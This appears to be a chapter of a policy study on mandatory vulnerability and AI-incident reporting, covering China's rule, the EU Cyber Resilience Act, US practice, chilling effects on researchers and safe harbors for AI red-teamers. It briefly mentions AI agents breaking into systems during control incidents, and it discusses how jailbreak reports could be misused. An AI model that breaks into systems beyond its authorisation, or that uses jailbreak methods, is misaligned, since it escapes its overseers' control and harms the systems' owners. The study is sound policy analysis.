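The evidence from China is detailed, but it is patchy on the handover of reports for state use and on timing, and mixed on whether the hackers needed the law.

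### From the ministry's database to the spies

China requires providers to report flaws within two days, which gives the state technical details early. Providers don't have to submit a working exploit, but a competent hacker could often write one from the technical description. Foreign companies file too. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found a handful of foreign firms on the list of companies that submit flaws in their own products to MIIT's database for industrial control systems.

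Most of the study concerns what happens after MIIT passes the filings to CNCERT, the national response team. CNCERT runs an older database, CNVD, whose charter has it distribute reports to partner organisations, which are supposed to use them in the security services they sell. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Others are Beijing Topsec, an army contractor that the study links to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to mount and stop long-running intrusions. In principle, a flaw that a company reports to MIIT can therefore reach the MSS through CNCERT.

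| Link in the chain | What supports it | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Companies file unpatched flaws with MIIT | The regulation and MIIT's lists of contributors | Documented |
| MIIT passes the filings to CNCERT and the police centre | The regulation requires it | The duty is documented, the practice inferred |
| CNCERT puts them into CNVD | CNCERT runs CNVD | Inferred |
| CNVD's partners, including the MSS office, see them before a patch | CNVD's charter and partner lists | Access to CNVD data is documented, access to these filings inferred |
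| Partners give them to hacking units | The partners' other work | Inferred |
| Hacking units use them | A rise in Chinese zero-day use | Inferred |

Cary and Del Rosso infer from motive that the partners pass reports to the hacking units. Organisations with ties to offensive hacking, they write, "would be negligent if they did not utilize their access" to equip their operators. That is a fair guess about an intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso also cite a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the MSS was probably passing serious flaws from CNNVD, a separate database it runs, to its hackers and delaying their publication. But *Sleight of hand* does not trace any single flaw from a company's filing to an attack.

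One of its findings may even point the other way. CNVD's section on industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year between 2018 and 2020, but ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso conclude from this drop that MIIT is not telling makers about flaws that others have filed, since CNVD would have published those flaws once the makers had patched them. But CNVD would also publish fewer flaws if MIIT were keeping the filings from CNCERT, and Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the agencies are fighting over authority. If MIIT is withholding the filings, they would not reach the MSS office through CNCERT.

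The route to the police is shorter, because the regulation sends filings directly to the Ministry of Public Security, which hacks targets inside China. Someone posted files from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the employees' chats mention a request to the ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats concern contest entries rather than company filings, but the ministry receives both, and a contractor evidently thought it could ask for the entries.

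Official American statements go further than this evidence supports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission states as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government. That is well supported for submissions to CNNVD but is still an inference for the filings that the 2021 regulation requires.

### Whether the hackers had time, and whether they needed the law

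Cary and Del Rosso cite a Mandiant finding that in 2018 and 2019 about nine days passed between the report of a flaw and its patch. They argue from this that copying China's system would do little for US defence, because the government could not act on the reports in so short a time. Attackers also have to work within the nine days. If the flaw is filed with the government after two days, about seven remain before the patch, and attackers lose some of those while the filing passes between agencies and while they write an exploit, but a prepared team with targets in mind would still have enough time.

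Some makers are slower than the average, though. Tarn would have filed in China by Day 5 and patched its router on Day 41, leaving 36 days between the report and the patch. Half of its customers might still lack the update on Day 60, and a team that had the flaw early could attack them with a tested exploit while other attackers were still comparing the old and new code to find the flaw. Diversion would therefore be most useful for flaws in routers, industrial controllers and other equipment that makers patch slowly and owners update late.

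China's hackers also had other sources of flaws. CNNVD grew from 15 member companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023, and each must submit a quota of flaws to keep its place. Cary and Del Rosso add up the quotas and get at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical, from at least 1,190 researchers. These are minimums implied by the membership rules, because outsiders can't count what the MSS receives. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) dates the Chinese state's reshaping of its zero-day market to 2016, five years before the regulation. She told Lawfare that China probably has more people in offensive security than the United States, which matters because the trade depends so much on manual work. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* instead emphasizes a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers. On either account, the state had a good supply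 of flaws without the mandate.

Through the mandate, the Chinese government also learns of flaws that no contractor could have handed over, because a company found them in its own product or heard of them from an outsider like Ana. State hackers would have found some of these themselves. The gain is clearest for foreign makers, because the government previously had no legal way to demand their internal lists of bugs.

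### What a rise in zero-day attacks can prove

Microsoft reported in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and called the increase a "likely" result of the regulation. Cary and Del Rosso rely on this claim but add that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

The caution deserves more weight than they give it. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had caught Chinese groups using 10 zero-days in the year before the regulation and 16 in the year after. If such discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, two yearly counts will typically differ by about the square root of their sum, here about 5 (√26). A rise of six is only slightly larger, so chance alone could produce it.

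Several other things changed at the same time. Worldwide counts of exploited zero-days reached a record in 2021, but the regulation took effect only two-thirds of the way through that year. Investigators were getting better at spotting such attacks. CNNVD's membership was also growing, so a real rise could have come from that older pipeline.

Newer claims have not settled whether reports are diverted to state use. Recorded Future (2023) observed Chinese state groups sharing exploits and judged that national policy on vulnerabilities "likely enabled" this in part. Its undated *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* claims that Chinese law gives Beijing first access to, and complete control over, every newly discovered flaw. That overstates the regulation, which does not oblige independent finders to file. A better test would compare products whose makers file in China with similar products whose makers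 do not. If hackers receive the filings, Chinese attacks on unpatched flaws should have risen faster against products whose makers file. Some of MIIT's membership lists are public, so researchers could attempt this comparison.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

Other governments also keep some flaws for their own use. In the United States, agencies that find or buy a flaw that is not publicly known submit it to a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A board of officials from intelligence, military, police and civilian departments then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for government use. The board weighs how many people depend on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. The NSA, which uses such flaws, runs the secretariat.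 An official count for 2023 lists 39 disclosed flaws but does not include how many the agencies kept.

The charter appeared the same year an NSA exploit for Windows leaked. Criminals built the exploit into the WannaCry ransomware, which shut down computers in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch before the leak, so the victims were those who had not installed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, opposed the EU's reporting rule. It argued that hackers have broken into intelligence agencies' stores of flaws before, so a reporting duty puts users at risk even if every official behaves well.

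The American process decides whether the government tells a maker about a flaw, but a maker that files a mandatory report already knows about it. The process was not built to decide whether anyone may use the flaw before it is patched, so it offers no ready rule for flaws that companies report. American practice is still better than China's for flaws that the state finds itself, because China has published no comparable procedure.

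### The letter against the EU's 24-hour rule

The European Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would have given governments far more information than the final text does. Its *Article 11* (2022) required makers to notify ENISA within 24 hours of learning of an attack and to include "details concerning that vulnerability". In June 2023, civil-society organisations warned in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023) that dozens of agencies might end up with a live database of unpatched software. They asked for limits on the technical detail, a ban on offensive use and time for makers to fix the flaw, three safeguards that ApTI reproduces.

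In October, 56 security experts sent a second letter, warning that agencies could use the flaws for surveillance or lose them to thieves. The signatories included Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. According to R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements*, the experts asked legislators to require reports only within 72 hours after a fix became public, to exempt attacks that were part of good-faith research, and to explicitly ban using or sharing reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes.

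Legislators agreed to part of this. The final Act exempts good-faith research. It keeps the 24-hour deadline but postpones the full technical description until a remedy exists.

The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) does not include the requested ban on intelligence or offensive use. That leaves only the Act's general confidentiality clause, and an intelligence agency could argue that it complies by keeping the reports secret. The Act's preamble also leaves national security to the member states.

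Member states also changed who receives reports first. The Commission wanted manufacturers to report to ENISA, which is not an intelligence agency. Governments insisted on their own national response teams instead, as The Record reported in *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency*, and the final Act sends reports to the national team and ENISA at the same time. National teams are closer to the victims, which is a defensive reason to involve them, but they are also closer to intelligence agencies that want flaws to exploit. Chiara and Ajanovic, in *The Cyber Resilience Act as another brick in the (useless) wall*, argue that the national security exemption leaves governments' purchases of spyware, which depends on unpatched flaws, almost untouched.

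A report can be misused even if it leaves out technical detail. Suppose a European police force is using spyware that enters phones through an unknown flaw, and the phone's maker notices the attacks. In its 24-hour warning, the maker would name the product and report that someone has attacked it. If a contact in the national team passed the warning on, the police would learn that their spyware was about to stop working and could switch to another flaw or remove traces.

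### What a state could do with an AI report

A reported jailbreak is easier to use than a reported software flaw. Turning a description of a software flaw into an attack takes a programmer, but a jailbreak is often text that anyone can paste into a chat window. A government could use one to make a model do work that its developer forbids. The US government has at least a motive to do this. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict officials' use of its models, including for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. A state could also use the jailbreak against assistants that foreign companies have built on the same model.

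A reported jailbreak would quickly lose its value once the developer had filtered the method, and the developer could see from its logs who kept trying it. Skilled agencies can also make their own jailbreaks, as AISI has done, so a reported one would save them days or weeks of work. A state without those skills would gain more, and a jailbreak for an open-weight model would keep its value indefinitely.

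Evidence of a dangerous capability is safer to hand over if the report contains the model's scores and not the work behind them. An intelligence service could use the scores to decide which model is worth buying, demanding or stealing, but it might be able to use the work itself in attacks. Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). If a developer attached such a list to prove the model's skill, one filing could contain as many flaws as China's 151 CNNVD companies must submit in a year. All four conditions for diversion would then hold until the software makers patched the flaws. Reports of control incidents pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because an account of how an agent broke into a system describes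 a hole that others can use.

Third, a report can give the state proof that a developer has failed. This is of no use to hackers, but it helps officials who want something from the developer. It still helps them after the developer repairs the fault, and often only the developer has the logs. If the officials who receive the report can also punish the developer, they can use the proof without passing it to another agency.

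| Condition | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability | Proof of a developer's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable detail before a fix? | Yes, if the report includes the method | Only if it includes flaws or recipes the model produced | Yes, and it remains usable after the fix |
| Does it reach people who would use it? | Depends on who can read the file | Depends on who can read the file | Yes, if the recipient can also punish |
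| Is there time to use it? | Days for a closed model, no limit for an open-weight one | Months | No limit |
| Would they lack it otherwise? | Skilled agencies mostly would not | Partly, since agencies can test the model themselves | Usually, because only the developer has the logs |

### Pressure on the developer

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 began with a report about a jailbreak. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told White House officials what his staff had got Fable 5 to produce. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Froman (2026) notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Mondaq reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

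Whether this was diversion depends on the motive. The order's stated purpose was to keep hacking help away from foreigners. If that was the motive, officials used the report for protection, as intended, though clumsily. But the order seems to have removed little danger, and the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the limits on military use. There is no public evidence that the dispute drove the order. Mondaq also mentions reports that the government was intervening in OpenAI's releases, which suggests that it was not singling out one company. However, the letter was private, and Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that some of its details had still not come out, so outsiders could not compare the government's reasons with what it did.

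Since October, the White House has been building a channel for reporting AI model flaws. The recipient would be very close to agencies that could use the reports, because Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the work and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing the system. Dakota Cary explained China's law to The Record by asking Americans to imagine that companies had to report flaws to CISA and that the CIA and the NSA then became partners in the database. In the planned AI channel, Clayton, who oversees both of those agencies, chairs the body that demands the reports.

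Clayton's office coordinates intelligence work and does not hack anyone, and Michael's job is research, not operations. Neither role proves that either official intends to divert reports. The Force has also given part of its work to outsiders. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models. Still, Clayton helps set priorities for what the intelligence agencies collect, and Michael's department includes the NSA and buys AI from the companies that would report to him.

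In an October interview, Michael also vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI developers that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same interview he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. A month earlier, he had argued against regulating AI before release and in favour of enforcing existing law when something goes wrong, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

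That position is coherent, and a threat can make developers report things they would rather hide. But "cooperate" is undefined. If it means filing incident reports, the threat enforces a duty to report. If it also means accepting the Pentagon's terms for military use, a developer that files an honest report gives the Pentagon, its customer, a reason to punish it over a contract. Michael would need the Commerce Department to issue the controls, but in June that took about a day. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes safety talks that the administration kept secret while companies hoped to protect their federal contracts, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had agreed only to report incidents or also to accept the Pentagon's terms.

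### The case for sending reports to security agencies

A defender of this arrangement can argue that only intelligence agencies could use the reports. Judging whether a model really helps with a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work. Only these agencies can check whether a foreign government is already using a jailbreak, because the evidence is in intercepted messages. They also employ many of the people who can judge how serious an exploit is. Friendly governments combine cyber defence and intelligence on purpose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Services Australia also turned to a spy agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, after confirming the vulnerability in its Medicare portal.

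The argument for involving an intelligence agency is strong for weapons and for attacks by states. It is weaker for most jailbreaks, which the developer has to fix, and for most control incidents, where the owner of the affected system has to act. The State Department, which received the false visa applications, needed a phone call from Anthropic, not an intelligence assessment. Even where secret knowledge is essential, the intelligence agency does not need to receive every report. A civilian office with some security-cleared staff could receive them all, send the NSA the cases it needs help with, and record each referral.

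### Which safeguards would work

Withholding technical detail is the most dependable protection because it works even if the recipient is dishonest. But even a brief notification can sometimes be enough to build an exploit, as the European Commission concedes in its act on delayed sharing. The problem is worse for jailbreaks, which are often written in ordinary prose, so an accurate one-sentence summary may itself be the jailbreak. A rule could require the developer to tell the state which subjects the method gets the model to discuss, how often it succeeds and which models it affects, and to send the method itself only to the other developers that need to block it. The agency would then have to trust the developer's figures or ask to watch a test.

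Sending reports to a civilian agency protects against diversion less than it seems to, because the risk depends on everyone who can read them. China's law sends reports to MIIT, a civilian ministry, and the worry is about who else can get them through it. California's emergency-services office may likewise pass the incident reports it receives to the federal government.

An explicit ban on offensive use would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service, especially where the law exempts national security. It would be easier to enforce against the office that receives the reports. If the law forbids that office to share an unfixed flaw for any purpose except defence, its staff have a reason to refuse requests and could be penalised for agreeing. A ban is poorly suited to preventing pressure on developers, because a government should sometimes restrict a model over what a report revealed.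 The government could instead promise to put any such restriction in writing, give its reasons, and allow a court to review it.

Deletion suits the parts of a report that are dangerous for a limited time. An agency could erase the jailbreak method once the developer's filter is in place and keep the date, the harm and the cause, which it needs to see patterns across companies. But nobody can prove that every copy is gone, so deletion mainly protects against future thieves and governments.

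An audit can make the other promises believable. An inspector with a security clearance could check a log of everyone who opened each report and publish yearly totals of reports shared with intelligence agencies, including refusals. The American count of 39 disclosed flaws is hard to interpret without the number the government withheld. Closed models also allow a check that software did not. Tarn cannot see who attacks its routers, but a developer that runs its own model can search its logs for a reported jailbreak between the report and the fix. If the method suddenly appears from unfamiliar accounts, the developer has grounds to ask for the access log, although another researcher may have found the same trick.

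## Whether reporting duties silence researchers and companies

A reporting law can do harm even if no official misuses a report, because people who fear the consequences of reporting may produce fewer reports. The security experts who signed the 2023 letter against the EU's draft rule raised this objection alongside their warnings about espionage. The usual name for this loss is a chilling effect, and it can take three forms:

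- Outsiders stop looking for flaws.
- Outsiders keep looking, but report elsewhere or hide their names.
- Companies avoid learning things they would have to report.

If outsiders stop looking for flaws, the number of reports falls everywhere. If they move, it falls in one place and rises in another. If companies avoid looking for flaws, there is nothing to count, so researchers know least about this form of silence.

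### Chinese reports to Western companies

Software makers usually credit the finder by name in the notice that accompanies a patch. In *Dragon tails*, an Atlantic Council study, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) used these credits to test whether China's rule had discouraged Chinese researchers. They collected 24,100 records from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat, and matched each credited company to a country. They looked for a drop in Chinese credits at three dates: July 2020, when a draft law first revealed the reporting duty; July 2021, when the rule came out; and September 2021, when it took effect.

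The vendors' records showed very little evidence that the rule had an effect. F5 had never credited a Chinese company. The Apple and VMware data showed no significant change at any of the dates tested, and neither did separate counts for browsers and phone operating systems. At Red Hat, credits to Chinese companies fell sharply in April 2017, long before the rule was public, and began to recover in August 2020.

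Microsoft was the exception. Its credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. Scott and colleagues used the earlier months to forecast about 27 Chinese credits a month, with credits to everyone else used to adjust for how busy each month was. The actual average was under 11, an estimated shortfall of 61 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 86 per cent).

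The forecast shows that the drop was probably not chance, but it cannot identify the cause. The drop came a year before China published the rule, and one company accounts for most of it. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm, had 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies. Tencent's credits also largely stopped, but some months later, and two smaller Chinese firms more than doubled theirs. Scott and colleagues conclude that the American sanction explains the drop better than the Chinese rule. They also considered Microsoft's July cut in rewards for some types of flaw, but it came ten days after Qihoo's credits had largely stopped.

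Some of the drop may be due to the departure of Yuki Chen, Qihoo's most productive finder of Microsoft flaws, who left in 2020 with several colleagues to found a company called Cyber Kunlun. According to War on the Rocks, Qihoo's reports to Microsoft then dropped dramatically while the new firm's rose. Chen reported 106 flaws to Microsoft in 2020, about nine a month, which is roughly half of the monthly shortfall of 17. A sanction and a few resignations can therefore cause a drop that looks like the chilling effect of a law.

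### Reports without names

As Microsoft credited fewer flaws to Chinese contributors, the number credited to individuals, to companies the study could not place in a country, or to nobody rose by a similar amount. One explanation is that Chinese researchers kept reporting but hid their names, since a public credit could show the ministry that they had told Microsoft about a flaw without telling the ministry. Another, from Scott and colleagues, is that Microsoft received many flaws from Qihoo before the sanction and chose not to name the company when it published them. The rise lasted about five months, which would fit a backlog of Qihoo's reports.

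A third possible explanation is that researchers changed jobs. The study assigned countries to companies but not to individuals, so a researcher who left Qihoo and took credit under his own name would have dropped out of the Chinese count. If the forecast counted these individual credits as foreign, it also overstated how many Chinese credits to expect.

Later data do not support a lasting shift to anonymity. In *From Vegas to Chengdu*, published by ETH Zurich, Benincasa (2024) counted reports to the Microsoft, Apple and Google Android bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports. The monthly figures and shares below are calculated from his counts, because some of his printed percentages don't match them.

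| | Chinese reports a month, 2017–20 | Chinese reports a month, from 2021 | Chinese share, 2017–20 | Chinese share, from 2021 | Anonymous reports a month, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (to end of 2023) | 18 | 22 | 27% | 18% | 15, then 9 |
| Android (to end of 2023) | 19 | 19 | 49% | 37% | None listed |
| Apple (to January 2022) | 6 | 11 | 15% | 28% | 16, then 13 |

Chinese researchers kept reporting vulnerabilities to Western companies under China's reporting rule, and anonymous reports became rarer. China's share of the reports Microsoft received fell because reports from the rest of the world nearly tripled, from 33 to 91 a month. If Chinese reports had grown as fast, there would have been about 50 a month, so the rule may have limited their growth. Sanctions and job changes could also have limited it.

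Neither study can settle the matter. Benincasa starts his later period in January 2021, eight months before the rule took effect. The Microsoft data in *Dragon tails* cover the 20 months after June 2020, only about six of them under the rule. Credits are dated by publication, so a flaw published in October 2021 may have reached Microsoft in July, before the rule applied. Stewart Scott, who led the *Dragon tails* study, said it might be too early to tell, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*. Software makers also typed the credited names by hand, spelling Qihoo several ways, and the same flaw can appear in more than one notice.

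Money may explain why so many researchers kept reporting flaws. Microsoft pays up to $250,000 for a critical flaw in its products, while Tencent's programme pays at most $6,425, according to Benincasa. The rule also lets researchers report flaws in Microsoft's products to Microsoft, because its ban on sending unpublished flaws abroad exempts the product's own maker.

The best evidence that researchers switch targets before they quit comes from a change in technology. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could search their own code for flaws. Outside researchers did not get access and had to compete with much better-equipped teams inside those companies. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed people who had previously worked only on those companies' code. After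 the launch, they reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were no less likely to be active in a given month.

Legal fear may work differently, since a researcher who is afraid of her own government cannot escape it by switching to another product. But when a burden applies to only some products, Mosk's result suggests that researchers will move to the others. If a study counts reports at only one company, as both studies of Microsoft do, researchers who switched products can look like researchers who stopped reporting.

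### Alibaba and Log4Shell

In 2022 Scott and colleagues knew of only one case in which China might have enforced its rule, and it involved a company that had reported a flaw. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw he had found in the foundation's Log4j, a free component that programs use to record events. Attackers could exploit the flaw, later called Log4Shell, by sending a line of text, for instance in Minecraft's chat. By one estimate, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. By 9 December Chen had written again to warn Apache that others were discussing the flaw.

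Like Ana with Tarn's router, Chen Zhaojun told the maker, Apache, and kept quiet. China's industry ministry, MIIT, apparently learned of the flaw about two weeks after Apache did, according to Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity*. In late December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

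It is unclear which rule Alibaba had broken. It had told Apache about the flaw, as Article 7 requires, and the two-day filing rule covers only flaws in a provider's own products. But any Alibaba product containing Log4j had the flaw, so MIIT could have argued that a filing was due by 26 November. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more probably relied on a clause in its contract with Alibaba. War on the Rocks reports that Alibaba was fined, but *Dragon tails* mentions no fine over Log4Shell, only an unrelated $2.8 billion antitrust fine earlier that year.

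A six-month suspension is a mild penalty for a company of Alibaba's size, but uncertainty about which rule it broke made the suspension a stronger warning. A security team that is unsure of the rules will report everything to the state to be safe, including flaws in other people's products. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, saw a possible "chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure". The ministry's restraint in another case made the warning sharper. The online retailer Pinduoduo had about 100 engineers and product managers look for flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on users, and it faced no regulatory consequences, according to War on the Rocks.

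Benincasa thinks the Alibaba case "possibly" made Chinese researchers afraid to report to foreign companies. His counts show no fall in such reports, but researchers could have responded by telling the ministry as well as the software's maker. The number of reports to Microsoft would then stay the same, while the Chinese state would learn of each flaw before it was patched. If so, the case would have increased the risk of diversion without silencing anyone.

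The rule has also led others to share less with Chinese companies. Microsoft gives selected security firms early technical details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protections. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, a Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg after a Chinese hacking campaign in 2025 that it was blocking this access for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Similarly, if one country required AI developers to report any jailbreak they learned of to a state agency, developers elsewhere would have a reason not to warn companies there about methods that work on everyone's models.

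### Testing a model on somebody else's computers

Ana tested a router she owned, but anyone who tests ChatGPT or Claude does so on the developer's servers, through an account the developer can close and under terms it wrote. The developer of a closed model therefore has much more power over outside critics than Tarn has, and a tester faces three legal risks.

The most immediate constraint on researchers is the developer's terms of service. These usually forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. Monitoring systems cannot easily distinguish testers from attackers, so a careful researcher may lose her account halfway through her work.

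Computer-misuse law is more frightening but less likely to apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people do not break the law merely by misusing information they are allowed to see, but it left open whether written terms alone can limit access. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. That policy does not bind states or companies, and it may not cover a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because she has found a safety flaw rather than a security flaw.

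The third risk is copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024, US officials renewed an exemption for security research but refused a new one for research into bias and other harms in generative AI. They reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption could not fix.

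Europe leaves the legal protection of researchers mostly to national law. The preamble of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, asks member states to address researchers' "potential exposure to criminal liability" as far as possible, as quoted in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026). Scott and colleagues mention two people who faced legal trouble after finding flaws. A German researcher was investigated after finding flaws in a political campaign's polling app, and the state of Missouri threatened a reporter with legal action for noticing that its website exposed social security numbers.

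A reporting duty on developers could add to these existing risks. If a developer has to tell the government about every serious jailbreak, the name of an outsider who reports one to the developer may end up in a government file. The White House plan would store that file in a system designed by a Pentagon official. A foreign researcher, or one whose work embarrasses the government, has good reason to hesitate before reporting. The rule could avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to leave out the finder's identity unless she agrees to share it.

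If testers hesitate, some will choose open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without an account. The most capable closed models would then get the least outside scrutiny. Other testers may publish their findings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities to the US government, warns that finders without a trusted channel may go public too early and alert malicious actors. It also cites the US laws on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. A tester who gets such material from a model has to worry that even sending it to the right official could be an offence.

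### Safe harbors for AI testers

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who look for or report flaws in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers for two such promises. A legal safe harbor would commit developers not to sue over good-faith testing that follows their disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect testers from losing their accounts. Because developers can't easily tell which testers are honest, the paper suggests that they let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers and give anyone they suspend a fair appeal.

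The technical promise matters more in practice because developers rarely sue testers, but their systems can automatically close an account within minutes.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, extends the idea from testing to reporting. It asks researchers to use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, and asks developers to open broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers. It also proposes shared infrastructure to send each report to every company it concerns. Work on this has since begun with the FLARE-AI tool.

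AI developers have only partly adopted safe harbors for researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but they wrote these policies mainly for conventional bugs. They invite testers to attack their safeguards through separate programmes, often with conditions. For its 2025 bounty on biological jailbreaks, OpenAI chose participants from applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements as a condition of taking part. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published standard safe harbor terms for AI research that its clients can adopt. Other developers have done less, and some exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

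A government could make these promises compulsory. If it requires developers to report jailbreaks but lets them ban the people who find jailbreaks, it will receive fewer reports.

### When it pays not to look

Companies may respond to a reporting duty by testing less. Suppose a test costs a developer $200,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw early would save the developer $5 million in later damage, so the test is worth $500,000 on average and the developer runs it. Now suppose the law requires developers to report any flaw they find, and each report costs $4 million in delayed sales and official attention. Reporting adds an expected cost of $400,000, so the test loses $100,000 on average, and a company that cared only about money would skip it. The test would be worth running if a report cost less than $3 million.

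The calculation assumes that nobody else would find the flaw. If there were an even chance that an outsider would find it and force the same report, testing would add only half of the reporting cost, or $200,000, and the company would come out $100,000 ahead by testing. Outside research therefore gives companies a reason to look for flaws themselves, and a law that deters outside researchers makes it more profitable not to look.

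Reporting a flaw can have serious consequences, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over one jailbreak showed. A developer that finds a similar jailbreak in its own model can foresee that telling the government might lead to a withdrawal.

How far the argument applies depends on what triggers the duty to report. Under California's law a bad test result is not an incident, so the duty gives developers no reason to avoid tests. Representative Moran's bill would give them a reason, because it covers dangerous capabilities. In software, a duty triggered by discovery can produce thousands of reports. According to Mosk, Anthropic said that its Glasswing partners had identified more than 10,000 severe flaws within a month. China's rule would require a report on each flaw, while the EU's would require one only after somebody used the flaw in an attack.

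Chinese companies have at least kept looking for flaws. Mosk found that they published more of their own flaws after April 2026 than before, although nobody knows how many they would have found without the rule.

Event-based laws have a weaker version of the same problem, because a developer can avoid having to report by not searching its logs. No reporting law forced OpenAI or Anthropic to search their logs widely in the summer of 2026, which shows that companies have other reasons to look. But the attack on Hugging Face had put the whole industry under suspicion, and the searches drew complaints from the Australian prime minister, the Philadelphia police and the White House. A developer under less suspicion may put off searching its logs.

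### Compulsory tests and whistleblowers

The most direct reply is to make testing compulsory, so that a company cannot avoid the results. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and to document adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. But a developer can satisfy such a rule with a short, half-hearted test, and the resulting low score then makes the model look safe. Governments can reduce this problem by running their own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute does and as the American AI Security Act would have the NSA do. A developer then gains little from staying ignorant of its model's flaws, because the government can find them itself.

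Whistleblower law deals with companies that hide what they learn. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

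If managers cancel a test, employees can reveal the cancellation even though there is no result to disclose. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so cancelling a test promised in the framework would be a breach that an employee could report. Cancelling a test the framework doesn't mention probably would not be. The act protects employees but not outside testers, who may have signed non-disclosure agreements.

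### Making a report safe to file

Liability protection lowers the cost of reporting. In the example above, a law that cut that cost from $4 million to $1 million would make the test worth $200,000 again. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless release by reporting it. The law could instead bar anyone from using the report as evidence against the sender, while still letting courts and regulators act on facts they find in other ways.

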